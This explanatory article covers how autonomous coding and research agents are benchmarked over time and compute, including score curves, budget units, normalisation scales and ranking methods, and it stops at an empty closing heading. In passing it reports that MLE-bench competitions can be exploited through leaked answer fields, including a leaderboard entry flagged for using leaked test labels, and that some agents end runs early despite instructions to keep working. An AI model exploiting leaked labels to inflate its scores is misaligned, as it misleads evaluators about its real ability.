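# Measuring how autonomous research and coding agents perform over time and compute

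## Agent runs, scores and budgets

An autonomous research or coding agent is a language model that works through a technical task on its own. It repeatedly reads files, changes code, runs programs, checks the output and decides what to do next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a program that grades the result. Most benchmarks grade the agent once, when it has finished. That made sense when agents worked for a few minutes, but some 2026 benchmarks let an agent work on one task for 12 hours, and a few runs last three days. For runs this long, a single final grade shows little about when the agent made progress or how much time it wasted.

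### What happens in a run

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 optimisation tasks, describes several models' runs on a task that starts with a slow but correct C program. The program computes attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. It takes about 750 milliseconds, and the agent has two hours to make it faster. The agent can edit the code, time it with a local script, look for the slow parts and try again. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 edited and timed the program 44 times in roughly 40 minutes and reduced its running time to 18 milliseconds. The human-written reference solution, which agents cannot see, takes 100 milliseconds.

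*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle as three operations repeated at every step. First, the agent looks at its memory and the workspace (the files it is working on) and produces a short rationale and an action, such as "run this script". The environment then carries out the action, which may change the workspace, and returns an observation, such as an error message or an accuracy. Finally, the agent adds the rationale, action and observation to its memory. Because a workspace exists after every step, an evaluator who keeps copies can grade the work after any step, not only at the end.

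A run can stop because the agent declares itself done, its time is up, or a rule ends it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex try one idea per experiment and undo the change unless the score improves. They stop after 30 experiments or one hour, or earlier if about 15 experiments have brought no improvement.

The software that imposes rules of this sort is the *harness*. It gives the model tools, manages its memory and helps determine when it stops. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed how much the harness matters by running the same model, GPT-4o, in three harnesses on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Two general-purpose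 harnesses tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although the instructions told the agent to keep improving its solution for the full 24 hours. AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle competitions, kept prompting the model for a better solution until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidates. The model reached medal level in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, against 4.4% and 0.8% with the other two. Persistence is probably not the only reason, since AIDE was also designed for this kind of task.

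The gap between harnesses hasn't closed with newer models. When Xu and colleagues moved Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, from one harness to another, its mean score on 25 tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second harness came with a prompt telling the model not to submit its first working version.

The *budget* is the limit on what a run may use. It is most commonly set in hours, but can also be set in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), dollars, steps or experiments. Benchmarks often combine these limits. One task in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) allows 12 hours and $10 of model use. The system-optimisation tasks in *AIM* (2026) allow 300 experiments and six hours, and the search ends when the agent reaches either limit.

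### The score the agent sees and the score that counts

The program that scores a submission is the *verifier*. In most designs the agent can also measure its own progress while it works. The agent sees the *validation score* during the run and can optimise against it. The *hidden-test score* comes from data or checks that the agent never sees. The two should be kept separate because an agent that tries a hundred variants and keeps whichever scores best will select partly for quality and partly for luck on that particular measurement. Chan and colleagues found that human Kaggle entrants also sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they graded agents against the private one.

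*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents improve machine-learning algorithms, separates the agent's run from the final scoring about as strictly as possible. For four hours the agent may edit code, train models and check a fast approximate metric as often as it likes. Only its source code is kept, without any trained models or notes. An evaluator frozen before the first run then executes that code, for up to 12 more hours if the task involves training, and computes the metric that decides the result. *Epi* (2026) describes a less strict arrangement for operations-research problems, in which the agent sees its results on two development instances and its best program then runs once on four others. The separation is much weaker in *ResearchGym*, because the agent can call the grader during the run.

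The *final score* is the score of what the agent hands in when the run ends. The *best-so-far score* is the highest score the run has reached at a given moment, so it never goes down. The two are often equal at the end of a run, but the final score can be lower if the agent breaks, loses or fails to recognise its best work. On the attention task, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time and left a version that was slower than one it had already measured. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster program than the one it submitted, but discarded it after wrongly judging that it broke the rules.

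A *score curve* plots the score against the budget used. A curve of the best score so far rises in steps with flat stretches between them, while a curve of the current workspace's score can also fall. Whether the curve shows validation or hidden-test scores also matters, because a rising validation curve may partly reflect improvement only on the visible metric. A model's *time horizon* is a separate measure. It is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

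### Scores that can keep rising, and tests that pass or fail

Some tasks are open-ended, such as making a program faster, training a more accurate model or finding a shorter delivery route. In these tasks, another hour of work may always improve the result, and a partial improvement earns partial credit. When speeding up a program, for example, Opus 4.6 passed the human reference at 100 milliseconds and went on to reach 18, and perhaps 15 was possible.

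Bug repair, by contrast, is scored as pass or fail. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that users of 12 popular Python projects had reported on GitHub. The model has to write a patch, which the verifier applies before running the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the official repair, and a median of 51 others check that everything else still works. The model scores 1, the maximum, if the patch applies and every test passes, and 0 otherwise, however close it came. The score curve of a single run is therefore either one step from 0 to 1 or a flat line at 0, and a more gradual curve appears only when one averages over many tasks or runs.

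Benchmark makers partly decide whether a task is scored as pass/fail or on a continuous scale. Huang and colleagues took tasks with a continuous metric, such as the accuracy of an image classifier, and counted a run as a success if it beat the starting code by 10%. A medal on MLE-bench is likewise a pass mark on a score that can improve further. Xu and colleagues chose a continuous scale because most submissions to their tasks score between the starting program and the expert's, and a pass mark would give nearly all of them the same result.

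### From five hours to three days

MLAgentBench, which later research benchmarks built on, had 13 tasks and gave most agents at most 50 actions and five hours. Huang and colleagues graded the workspace at every step and plotted the average, which most later benchmarks did not do. Accuracy generally got worse the longer the agents ran, because more time mostly gave agents of that period more chances to break something. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that did not follow this pattern.

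SWE-bench also appeared in October 2023. In its first evaluation, the model received a bug report and some files that a search program had picked out, then wrote one patch, so there was no agent run. Claude 2, the best model in that evaluation, solved 1.96% of the problems. It only made sense to ask how the result depends on the length of the attempt after developers put models into harnesses that let them explore the project and run its tests.

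The standard time limit rose to a day in 2024, when MLE-bench gave each agent 24 hours per competition. Chan and colleagues also let GPT-4o, now an old model, run for 100 hours, saving a snapshot of its best attempt every hour. With about four times as long, the share of competitions in which it won a medal rose by about a third, from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest slowly after that. The count sometimes fell because AIDE chose its "best" attempt imperfectly. RE-Bench also came out in 2024. *Argus* (2026) describes it as a comparison of agents with human experts in open-ended research engineering.

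By 2026, runs of 12 hours or more had become common for research tasks. ResearchGym, which asks agents to beat the baselines of recent conference papers without seeing the papers' own methods, sets limits of 12 to 24 hours. AIRS-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a high-end GPU, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) gives each agent three 12-hour runs on each of 15 medical prediction tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has the longest runs, with at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and 72 hours on a subset of 18. But AutoLab's limits start at two hours, and one-hour experiments continue to appear.

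Longer runs made the single final score harder to defend for a few reasons, the simplest being that more can happen before the run ends. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can reach the same final score by finding a good direction early or by finding one after long trial and error. The difference matters to someone who wants a usable result by the afternoon.

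Agents also leave time unused or spend it with little result, and the final score does not show which. In AutoLab's overall ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 have similar averages, 0.38 and 0.36. DeepSeek V4 Pro frequently used up its whole budget without submitting anything, while GPT-5.4 often submitted after very little exploration and left most of its time unused. A developer would need opposite remedies for these two problems. In ResearchGym, the performance of an agent built on GPT-5 levelled off after about nine hours, so it gained little from much of its 24-hour budget.

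These evaluations are also expensive. The AutoLab evaluation used 2,544 hours and 8.6 billion tokens. Li and colleagues ran seven models on the same 36 tasks, three times each, and spent around $100,000 on model use alone. Keeping only one score per run therefore seems wasteful, particularly when the agent has produced gradable versions throughout the run.

### Two invented runs

Suppose, for example, that two agents, A and B, work on the same open-ended task for 24 hours, and an evaluator records each agent's best-so-far score on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent A reaches 0.40 at hour 1 and 0.50 at hour 4, then finds nothing better. Agent B reaches 0.10 at hour 2, 0.30 at hour 6 and 0.60 at hour 16. Each agent has a score of 0 before its first result and submits its best version at the end.

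| Time since the start | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Before hour 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 1 to hour 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hour 2 to hour 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Hour 4 to hour 6 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hour 6 to hour 16 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Hour 16 to hour 24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

B has the higher final score, 0.60 to A's 0.50. Neither agent has a result during the first hour, but A then leads until hour 16.

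## How benchmarks compute and report a final score

A leaderboard would list only the final scores of agents A and B. To compute such scores, benchmark makers pick one version of the agent's work from each run, measure it, convert the measurement to a common scale, and average over runs and tasks. Benchmarks differ in how these steps are done, and the differences sometimes determine which agent ranks first.

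### Which version counts

The simplest rule is to grade the agent's work as it stands when the run ends. AutoLab's verifier does this by running the final program on inputs the agent hasn't seen. On the attention task, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus therefore got no credit for faster programs they had found earlier but not submitted.

Some harnesses keep every version and pick one automatically. AIRA-dojo, a harness from Meta that grows a tree of candidate programs, submits the one with the highest validation score. This protects the agent against a late mistake, but a lucky validation score can decide the result. *AI Research Preference Models* reports that a gap between validation and test performance had undermined long searches in AIRA-dojo, and the paper's experiments use a different evaluation protocol to avoid it.

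In MLGym, another harness, the agent chooses which solution is scored. It may submit as often as it likes without learning its hidden-test score, and only the final submission counts. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) ran agents in both harnesses on the same 20 research tasks, so the selection rule may account for part of the difference in scores between the two groups of agents.

Many runs produce nothing valid to grade. In AIRS-Bench, only 55.1% of runs, on average, ended with a valid submission, and the rest counted as 0. In AutoLab, 302 of the 1,188 runs by the 11 main models scored zero. MLE-bench entrants follow a similar convention. *Praxist* (2026), for example, counts competitions without a final score as no medal and keeps them in the total. Otherwise, an agent could raise its average by submitting only when its work had gone well.

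But a zero can have several causes. Xu and colleagues read through all 302 zeros in their results and found that some agents had run out of time or filled their context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Others submitted something wrong or no better than the starting program, or broke a rule of the task. A few zeros came from server errors and similar faults unrelated to the agent.

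### Medals, tests and rubrics

MLE-bench scores each attempt with the metric of the original Kaggle competition. One competition may use accuracy and another a prediction error, so averaging the raw scores would be meaningless. Chan and colleagues instead work out where the agent would have placed among the human teams and apply Kaggle's medal rules. In a competition with 200 teams, the top 80 earn at least bronze and the top 10 earn gold. With 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least bronze and the top 14 earn gold. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

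To make results comparable, Chan and colleagues recommend 24 hours per competition, one A10 GPU and at least three runs. They don't enforce this, but ask entrants to report any departure. The best agent of 2024 won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports one of the highest results so far, 70.7% after 24 hours on an A100, which is faster than the A10. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an average of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs.

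Some of the competitions have flaws that agents can exploit. For example, one asks which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but its data include a field for the giver's username that reveals the answer. In April 2026 the top entry on the official leaderboard scored 77.8% but was marked as having used leaked test labels. The two best unmarked entries both scored 61.3%. Chan and colleagues have postponed repairs to a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would make existing entries incomparable with new ones.

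A medal count also discards a lot of information. An agent that just misses bronze gets the same 0 as one that submits nothing, and on some competitions the top human score is barely better than the median, so a tiny difference in score separates gold from no medal. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several versions of an agent on 17 competitions, with three runs on each. The basic version won gold in 11.8% of its runs (six golds) and a version called Fusion in 5.9% (three). Yet Fusion produced a valid submission far more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average position among the human entrants was 10.4 percentile points higher. One competition accounted for 17 of the 31 golds across all versions. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the average percentile, which seems right for such a small set of tasks.

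Medal colour can also affect how agents rank on the full benchmark. *Pro² Agent* reports that the agent from *MLEvolve* (2026) had a lower medal rate than its own (65.3% against 70.7%) but a higher gold-medal rate (34.7% against 24.0%). MLEvolve's agent had 12 hours, half as long as Pro² Agent, but ran on a newer GPU. Which agent is better depends on whether the user wants decent results on most problems or excellent results on as many as possible.

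SWE-bench scores an agent 1 or 0 on each bug report, and the final score is the percentage of 1s, without any conversion. The benchmark doesn't set a time limit, so the budget depends on the harness and can differ between published scores.

A project may reject a patch that passes a benchmark's tests. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a post on this called "Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, who worked on the post, explains that its title says "many" rather than "most" because project maintainers also reject a good share of patches written by people. The percentage of solved problems therefore probably overstates how much of the work is ready to use, but by less than it would seem if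 we assumed that maintainers accept every patch written by a person.

In PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Almost every attempt would fail somewhere, so a pass/fail test would barely distinguish between them. Graders instead use a rubric, a list of small weighted requirements, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent has met. Lupidi and colleagues report 8,316 requirements in total, or about 400 per paper. An agent that writes the right training code but never gets the experiments to run can still earn partial credit. But two agents can get the same score for quite different work, for example if one meets the easy requirements of every part and the other meets all the requirements of a single part.

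### Linear and logarithmic scales

Tasks with a continuous metric need another kind of conversion before their results can be averaged. A *normalised score* is a raw metric rescaled between fixed reference points. AutoLab uses the starting program and the expert's solution as reference points, and it has two different formulas for placing the agent's result between them.

For metrics with natural limits they use a linear scale, with 0 at the starting program and 1 at the expert's solution. If the attention task used this scale, a program with a running time of *t* milliseconds would score:

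score = (750 − *t*) / (750 − 100)

For speed-ups, including the attention task, they use a logarithmic scale:

score = ½ × log(750 / *t*) / log(750 / 100)

On this scale the expert's solution scores 0.5, so agents that do better can score higher. Both formulas limit the score to between 0 and 1. The table shows the score from each formula for several running times.

| Running time | Speed-up | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
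|---|---|---|---|
| 750 ms (starting program) | 1× | 0 | 0 |
| 375 ms | 2× | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 200 ms | 3.75× | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 100 ms (expert's solution) | 7.5× | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 ms | 15× | 1 | 0.67 |
| 18 ms (Claude Opus 4.6) | 42× | 1 | 0.93 |

The linear scale gives more than half of the available credit for the first doubling of speed and none for the improvement from 100 to 18 milliseconds. The logarithmic scale gives 0.17 for every doubling until the score reaches 1 at about 13 milliseconds.

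The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose agents C and D each work on two tasks with the same reference points as the attention task. C does very well on one task and poorly on the other, while D does fairly well on both.

| Agent | First task | Second task | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18 ms | 600 ms | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| D | 200 ms | 200 ms | 0.85 | 0.33 |

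D leads clearly on the linear scale and C on the logarithmic one. The linear average depends on how many milliseconds the agent saves, and D's two programs take 400 milliseconds together while C's take 618. D would still lead on a linear scale without the cut-off at 1. The logarithmic average depends on the product of the improvement factors, which is about 52 for C and 14 for D. D is better for someone who runs both programs equally often. But C's result may be more impressive engineering, and designers who want a benchmark to keep separating strong agents have good reason to use logarithms.

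AutoLab's overall score averages results from two kinds of task. Matching the expert earns 1 on one kind and 0.5 on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest average, 0.68, but this does not mean it reached 68% of expert performance. Time budgets range from 2 to 12 hours depending on the task.

AIRS-Bench uses logarithms in another way. Its tasks come from published machine-learning papers, and many of the metrics have a perfect value, such as an accuracy of 1. Lupidi and colleagues start from the distance between a result *s* and this perfect value:

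φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − perfect value|

Moving from an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.99 then counts as much as moving from 0.99 to 0.999, because both cut the remaining error to a tenth. The normalised score compares the agent with the worst valid result of any agent in the evaluation and with the best published result:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

One AIRS-Bench task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best published accuracy was 0.905, and one agent reached 0.931 by combining two language models. If we assume for illustration that the worst run had an accuracy of 0.50, the agent scores 1.19 on AIRS-Bench's logarithmic scale, which isn't capped at 1. It would score 1.06 on a linear scale. An accuracy of 0.80 would earn 0.55 on the logarithmic scale and 0.74 on the linear one. The logarithmic scale therefore gives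 lower scores to mediocre results and higher scores to results that beat the best published one.

Lupidi and colleagues also computed all their results on a linear scale, which shows how much the choice of scale matters. They tested agents that search a tree of solutions and agents that work along a single line. Averaged over all 20 tasks, the tree-search agents score 0.33 and the single-line agents 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, the averages are 0.47 and 0.43. The tree-search agents lead on both scales, but their advantage is 35% on the logarithmic scale and only 9% on the linear one.

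Each run in AIRS-Bench gets 24 hours on one H200 GPU, and each agent makes at least ten runs per task. The best average score in the original February 2026 evaluation was 0.40. *AI Research Preference Models* reports 0.684 for AIRA-dojo with a newer language model, and 0.729 after adding a component that runs small pilot experiments to decide which idea to try next. Most of the rise is probably real, but scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, because the lower reference point for scoring is the worst result among the agents evaluated and can move whenever that set of agents changes.

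### Averaging over tasks and runs

Benchmarks usually compute a final score by averaging over the runs of each task and then over the tasks. Small differences in the method can change how models rank. Xu and colleagues report both a plain average and Dominance, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks. MiMo V2.5 Pro has a slightly higher average than GLM-5 (0.45 against 0.43), but GLM-5 has the higher Dominance (0.57 against 0.53). A few very good results can raise a model's average, but Dominance ignores the size of each win.

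A final score can also combine repeated runs in more than one way. ScienceFlow's 70.2% is the average of three runs, and it would be 72% if a competition counted whenever any of the three runs won a medal. *Praxist* ran each setup only once on the 75 competitions, so its results don't show how much its medal rates would vary by chance.

Two scores reported for the same benchmark may not measure the same thing. *AIM* reports 67.0% on AutoLab's system-optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 scores 0.67 in the same category, but AIM's score covers 5 tasks and Opus 4.6's covers 15. AIM also runs in its own harness with a limit of six hours per task, while AutoLab's attention task normally allows two.

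### When a final score is enough

One advantage of final scores is that they take less compute than grading every version an agent produces. One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and grading then only requires checking one file of predictions per competition. This advantage is larger when grading is slow. In AI4AI-Bench, a single evaluation can take up to 12 hours, so grading every version from a four-hour run would take many times more compute time than the run.

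A final score can also be used to compare very different agents, because the grader needs only the submission. Of the 26 entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard in April 2026, 12 had no public source code. Outsiders can't rerun these agents to record their progress, but they can still compare their final results with those of the other entries.

The final score measures what the user receives. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight gets one program in the morning and may not care how often it broke along the way. From this point of view, it is also fair to grade the version the agent submits, even if an earlier one was better, because the user would never have seen the earlier version.

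A final score is enough for such a user if the benchmark's budget matches their own. It is enough for more users if every agent's curve has flattened before the budget ends. If all agents in a 24-hour benchmark stop improving by hour 10, the final scores apply to anyone with a budget of at least ten hours, though someone with two hours might still need the curve. PaperBench seems to have been close to this situation when it came out in April 2025. The strongest models of the time levelled off after a few hours, according to joelbkr, who expects the models of April 2026 to make better use of a longer budget.

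Recent agents are often still improving when their time runs out. ScienceFlow had medal-winning results in 35 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions after four hours, and in 54 by the end. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 when given 48. These final scores depend heavily on the time limit the benchmark makers chose.

A flat curve can also mislead, because an agent that stops working has a flat curve too. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a *base model*, a language model that has only learned to continue text. There are four base models, and the agent trains them to do well on five existing tests. Some agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models, stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. Their final scores fairly measure what they did with the budget, but are weak evidence of what the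 same models could do if a harness kept them working.

A final ranking can be correct and still differ from the ranking earlier in the run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, the agent guided by pilot experiments finished first with 0.729, ahead of 0.711 for a version that ranks ideas by reasoning alone and 0.684 for the agent without guidance. Both guided versions had matched the unguided agent's final score after about 15 hours, which could have saved more than a third of the time. But pilot experiments take time, and the agent that used them improved slowly at the start. A user with only a few hours would have done better with the version that relies on reasoning alone.

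Agents A and B are a simpler example of the same problem. A 12-hour limit would have reversed their order, with A scoring 0.50 and B scoring 0.30. The final scores also don't show that A found nothing new for 20 hours.

An evaluator also cannot always tell when it is safe to stop. At hour 15, A's score had been flat for 11 hours and B's for 9, so both seemed to have finished. A benchmark with a 15-hour limit would have ranked A first, but B doubled its score an hour later.

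## What to count as the budget: hours, tokens, money or experiments

Whether agent A ranks above agent B can depend on the unit of the budget as well as its size, because an agent that uses few hours can use many tokens or cost a lot of money.

### Hours

Wall-clock time is the easiest budget to log. The harness records when the run starts and when each result arrives. This time includes everything the user waits for, including the model's replies, experiments and idle time, so it suits someone who needs a result by a set time.

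But how much an agent can do in an hour also depends on the company that serves the model. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour of its 12-hour runs. The interruptions may partly explain why GPT-5.4's later scores differed from a forecast based on its first 6.5 hours. The benchmark doesn't correct for them, on the grounds that anyone who deploys an agent for a day faces the same outages. This seems right for someone choosing a service now, but it is less helpful for judging the model itself, since a provider can repair its servers without changing the model.

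Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, on machines with six different levels of resources. Scores differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous setups, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarises the experiment. Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent. Resources beyond that helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before.

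Parallel work makes hours even harder to compare. An agent that trains eight models at once on eight GPUs uses eight GPU-hours every hour. A 12-hour limit is therefore a poor guide to compute unless the evaluator also states how many GPUs the agent could use.

### Tokens

Model providers return token counts with each reply, and the harness adds them up. The total doesn't depend on how fast the servers are. It does depend on what the evaluator decides to charge for, because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Over 100 steps the model reads

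1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens,

although the history never exceeds 100,000. Under a limit of one million tokens that covers both reading and writing, this agent would stop before step 45. If the limit covered only what the agent writes, it would have used at most a tenth of its budget by step 100.

Papers differ in which tokens they count toward the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts the agent's reasoning and code, but not the task description or the environment's replies. *PrimeScientist* (2026), which tests an agent for autonomous research, counts both input and output tokens.

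Token counts also leave out the compute that experiments use. A one-line command can start a ten-hour training run. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from 2025 on eight machine-learning research problems. Claude Code used an average of 9.06 million tokens per run and finished in 1.2 hours. The AI Scientist, a research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, used fewer tokens (5.45 million) but took 11.7 hours.

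The same number of tokens can represent different amounts of work for different models. Models split text into tokens differently, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

### Money

Dollars put model use and experiments on one scale:

cost = new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price + machine hours × hourly rate

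Cached input is text that the provider has processed recently and charges less for, such as the part of the history that hasn't changed since the last step. A scale in dollars can also include people's wages, which helps when comparing agents with human experts, as METR did on NanoGPT, a small language model.

The disadvantage of counting money is that the bill can change while the agent's work stays the same. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five agents wrote training tasks for another model. One of them, GLM-5.3, cost $746.55 because its cache never took effect. With the other agents' typical cache use it would have cost $168.20, and the paper reports costs based on this lower figure. That correction is reasonable for estimating what a user with a working cache would pay. The reported costs also exclude the agents' trial runs with the other model, so an agent that often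 tests its drafts looks cheaper than it is.

The choice between hours and dollars can change a ranking. Suppose agent A costs $20 an hour and agent B costs $2 an hour. Their runs are the same as before. A reaches 0.40 after $20 and 0.50 after $80. B reaches 0.10 after $4, 0.30 after $12 and 0.60 after $32.

| Budget | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.30 |
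| $16 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A scores higher at both times, but B scores higher at both dollar amounts. The dollar curves cross more than once, since A leads between $20 and $32. Running B for 24 hours cost $48, compared with $480 for A, so B has no measured score for budgets above $48. An evaluator could extend B's curve as a flat line from there, but that would assume that spending more would not improve B's score.

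AutoDataBench reports a similar result. The table shows the average time and money each agent needed per usable task, meaning one that passed the benchmark's checks for defects and difficulty.

| Agent | Minutes per usable task | Dollars per usable task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 202 | 27.69 |
| Kimi K3 | 244 | 11.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | 258 | 18.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 283 | 10.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 410 | 4.81 |

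GPT-5.6 Sol was the fastest and most expensive agent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the slowest and cheapest. Each agent produced only 5 to 10 usable tasks in 48 runs, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The elevenfold difference in spending per run, from $0.50 to $5.77, is much more reliable.

### Steps and experiments

A harness can also count steps, though a step may be anything from a single command to a full experiment. In FML-bench, a step is one idea, the code change that implements it and the experiment that tests it, and each run is allowed 100 steps. The average step took 11 to 14 minutes, depending on the agent, but the AI Scientist used about 50,000 tokens per step and Claude Code used 3.1 million. Claude Code also completed only about seven of its 100 steps on average, often because the model ended the run itself, so a comparison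 at 100 steps set it against an agent that took all 100.

Counting experiments makes more sense when they use most of the resources. *Rehearse* (2026) has an agent compare its ideas and predict their results before it chooses which to run. Over 4,000 training runs in total, this improved the final results for a given number of runs. The count leaves out the extra thinking, which is fair if a training run uses far more resources than the thinking does.

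PrimeScientist reports progress by attempts as well as by tokens. On five of six tasks, its agent needed fewer attempts than AutoResearch to reach a target score. But each agent's target was 90% of the other's best score, so the agent with the better final score had the easier target, and the attempt counts partly reflect final scores.

Yang and Cao (2026) make a general case in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* for counting evaluations, meaning the candidate solutions that the verifier scores. They argue that language models can propose solutions faster than anyone can check them. If each evaluation requires a laboratory experiment or a clinical study, the number of evaluations limits progress. A system that reaches the same final score with a tenth of the evaluations is then clearly better. They want evaluators to report how early a system finds good solutions as well as how good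 its best one is.

The final score and the speed of progress can favour different search methods. One study tested this by comparing four methods on 12 AutoLab tasks, with 500 evaluations and three runs per task for each method. Each method chooses which earlier program to edit next, and the same model then writes the edit in a single reply. On a task involving AES encryption, greedy search, which refines many programs separately, reached the highest final score, but beam search, which keeps only the best candidates from each round, improved faster and had the higher average over the run.

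The experiment gives weaker support for using evaluations as the budget unit. Checking a program on these tasks takes little time or compute, and Yang and Cao accept that search steps or model computation may be a better budget in such cases. The choice of unit makes little difference here because each evaluation follows exactly one model reply. But a real agent can think for an hour between evaluations or run many informal tests. Depending on the rule, the 44 timings that Claude Opus 4.6 made on the attention task would count as 44 experiments or none.

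An evaluation count also doesn't account for parallel work, which could change Yang and Cao's result for beam search. The first four rounds of beam search contain 3, 9, 27 and 81 programs, or 120 in total. If 64 machines are available and each program takes ten minutes to evaluate, the first three rounds take ten minutes each and the fourth takes 20, for a total of 50 minutes. A method that keeps all 64 machines busy evaluates 320 programs in that time. Beam search's fast start might disappear if the horizontal axis showed hours. A laboratory that pays for each experiment would still prefer to count evaluations, but one with plenty of equipment and a deadline might prefer hours.

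### What a deadline does to the run

An agent that knows it has 24 hours might spend the first 5 hours training one large model and have nothing to submit at hour 4. Given only 4 hours, the same agent might train a small model and submit it at hour 2. The first 4 hours of a 24-hour run are therefore not equivalent to a 4-hour run, at least for an agent that plans around its deadline.

It is unclear how well current agents adapt to a budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see how many tool calls they had left chose different strategies for large and small budgets. In one example without this information, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web by brute force and ran out of calls before it found the answer. Telling an agent its limit once may not be enough. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026)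 compared agents that were told the deadline only at the start of a timed negotiation with agents that were told the remaining time at every turn. Those told only at the start didn't reliably adapt to the deadline.

Models also differ in how they deal with time limits. *Timely Machine* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 makes better use of a tool for checking the time left, while GPT-5.1 tends to save time by reasoning in a single round. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to predict at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. Earlier work cited in *AgentTime* (2026) found that models made substantial errors when predicting their own running time.

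Most of this evidence comes from web searches, negotiations and reasoning problems, so the size of the effect in a day-long research run is unknown. The effect probably grows as agents become better planners. An agent that ignores its deadline works the same way under any limit until the harness stops it.

### Reading one run several times, or running several budgets

Evaluators can read scores for several budgets from the same long runs. EdgeBench does this with its 12-hour runs, in which Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 at hour 2, 45.7 at hour 4 and 51.3 at hour 12. Separate runs with limits of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours would take 42 hours per attempt, compared with 12 for a single run.

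Readings from one run are also easier to compare with each other. Separate runs differ by luck, so a 4-hour run can score lower than a 2-hour run even if the agent generally benefits from more time. But readings from a single run share the same luck, so one bad decision in the first hour can lower all six.

More importantly, the two methods measure different things. The reading at hour 2 shows what a user would have after interrupting an agent that expected to work for 12 hours, while a separate 2-hour run shows what the user would get by asking for a result in two hours. The separate run might score higher because the agent submits something simple early, or lower because it rushes and skips its tests. Likewise, ScienceFlow's 35 medal-winning results after four hours came from 24-hour runs, and it might win more or fewer medals with a 4-hour limit. The order of A and B at 12 hours would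 hold under a 12-hour limit only if both agents worked as they did under the 24-hour limit.

A compromise that needs little extra compute is to take the whole curve from long runs and add separate short runs on a few tasks. If the short runs' final scores are close to the long runs' scores at the same point, the deadline probably has little effect for that agent and harness.

### Kimi K3 with 45 and 180 minutes

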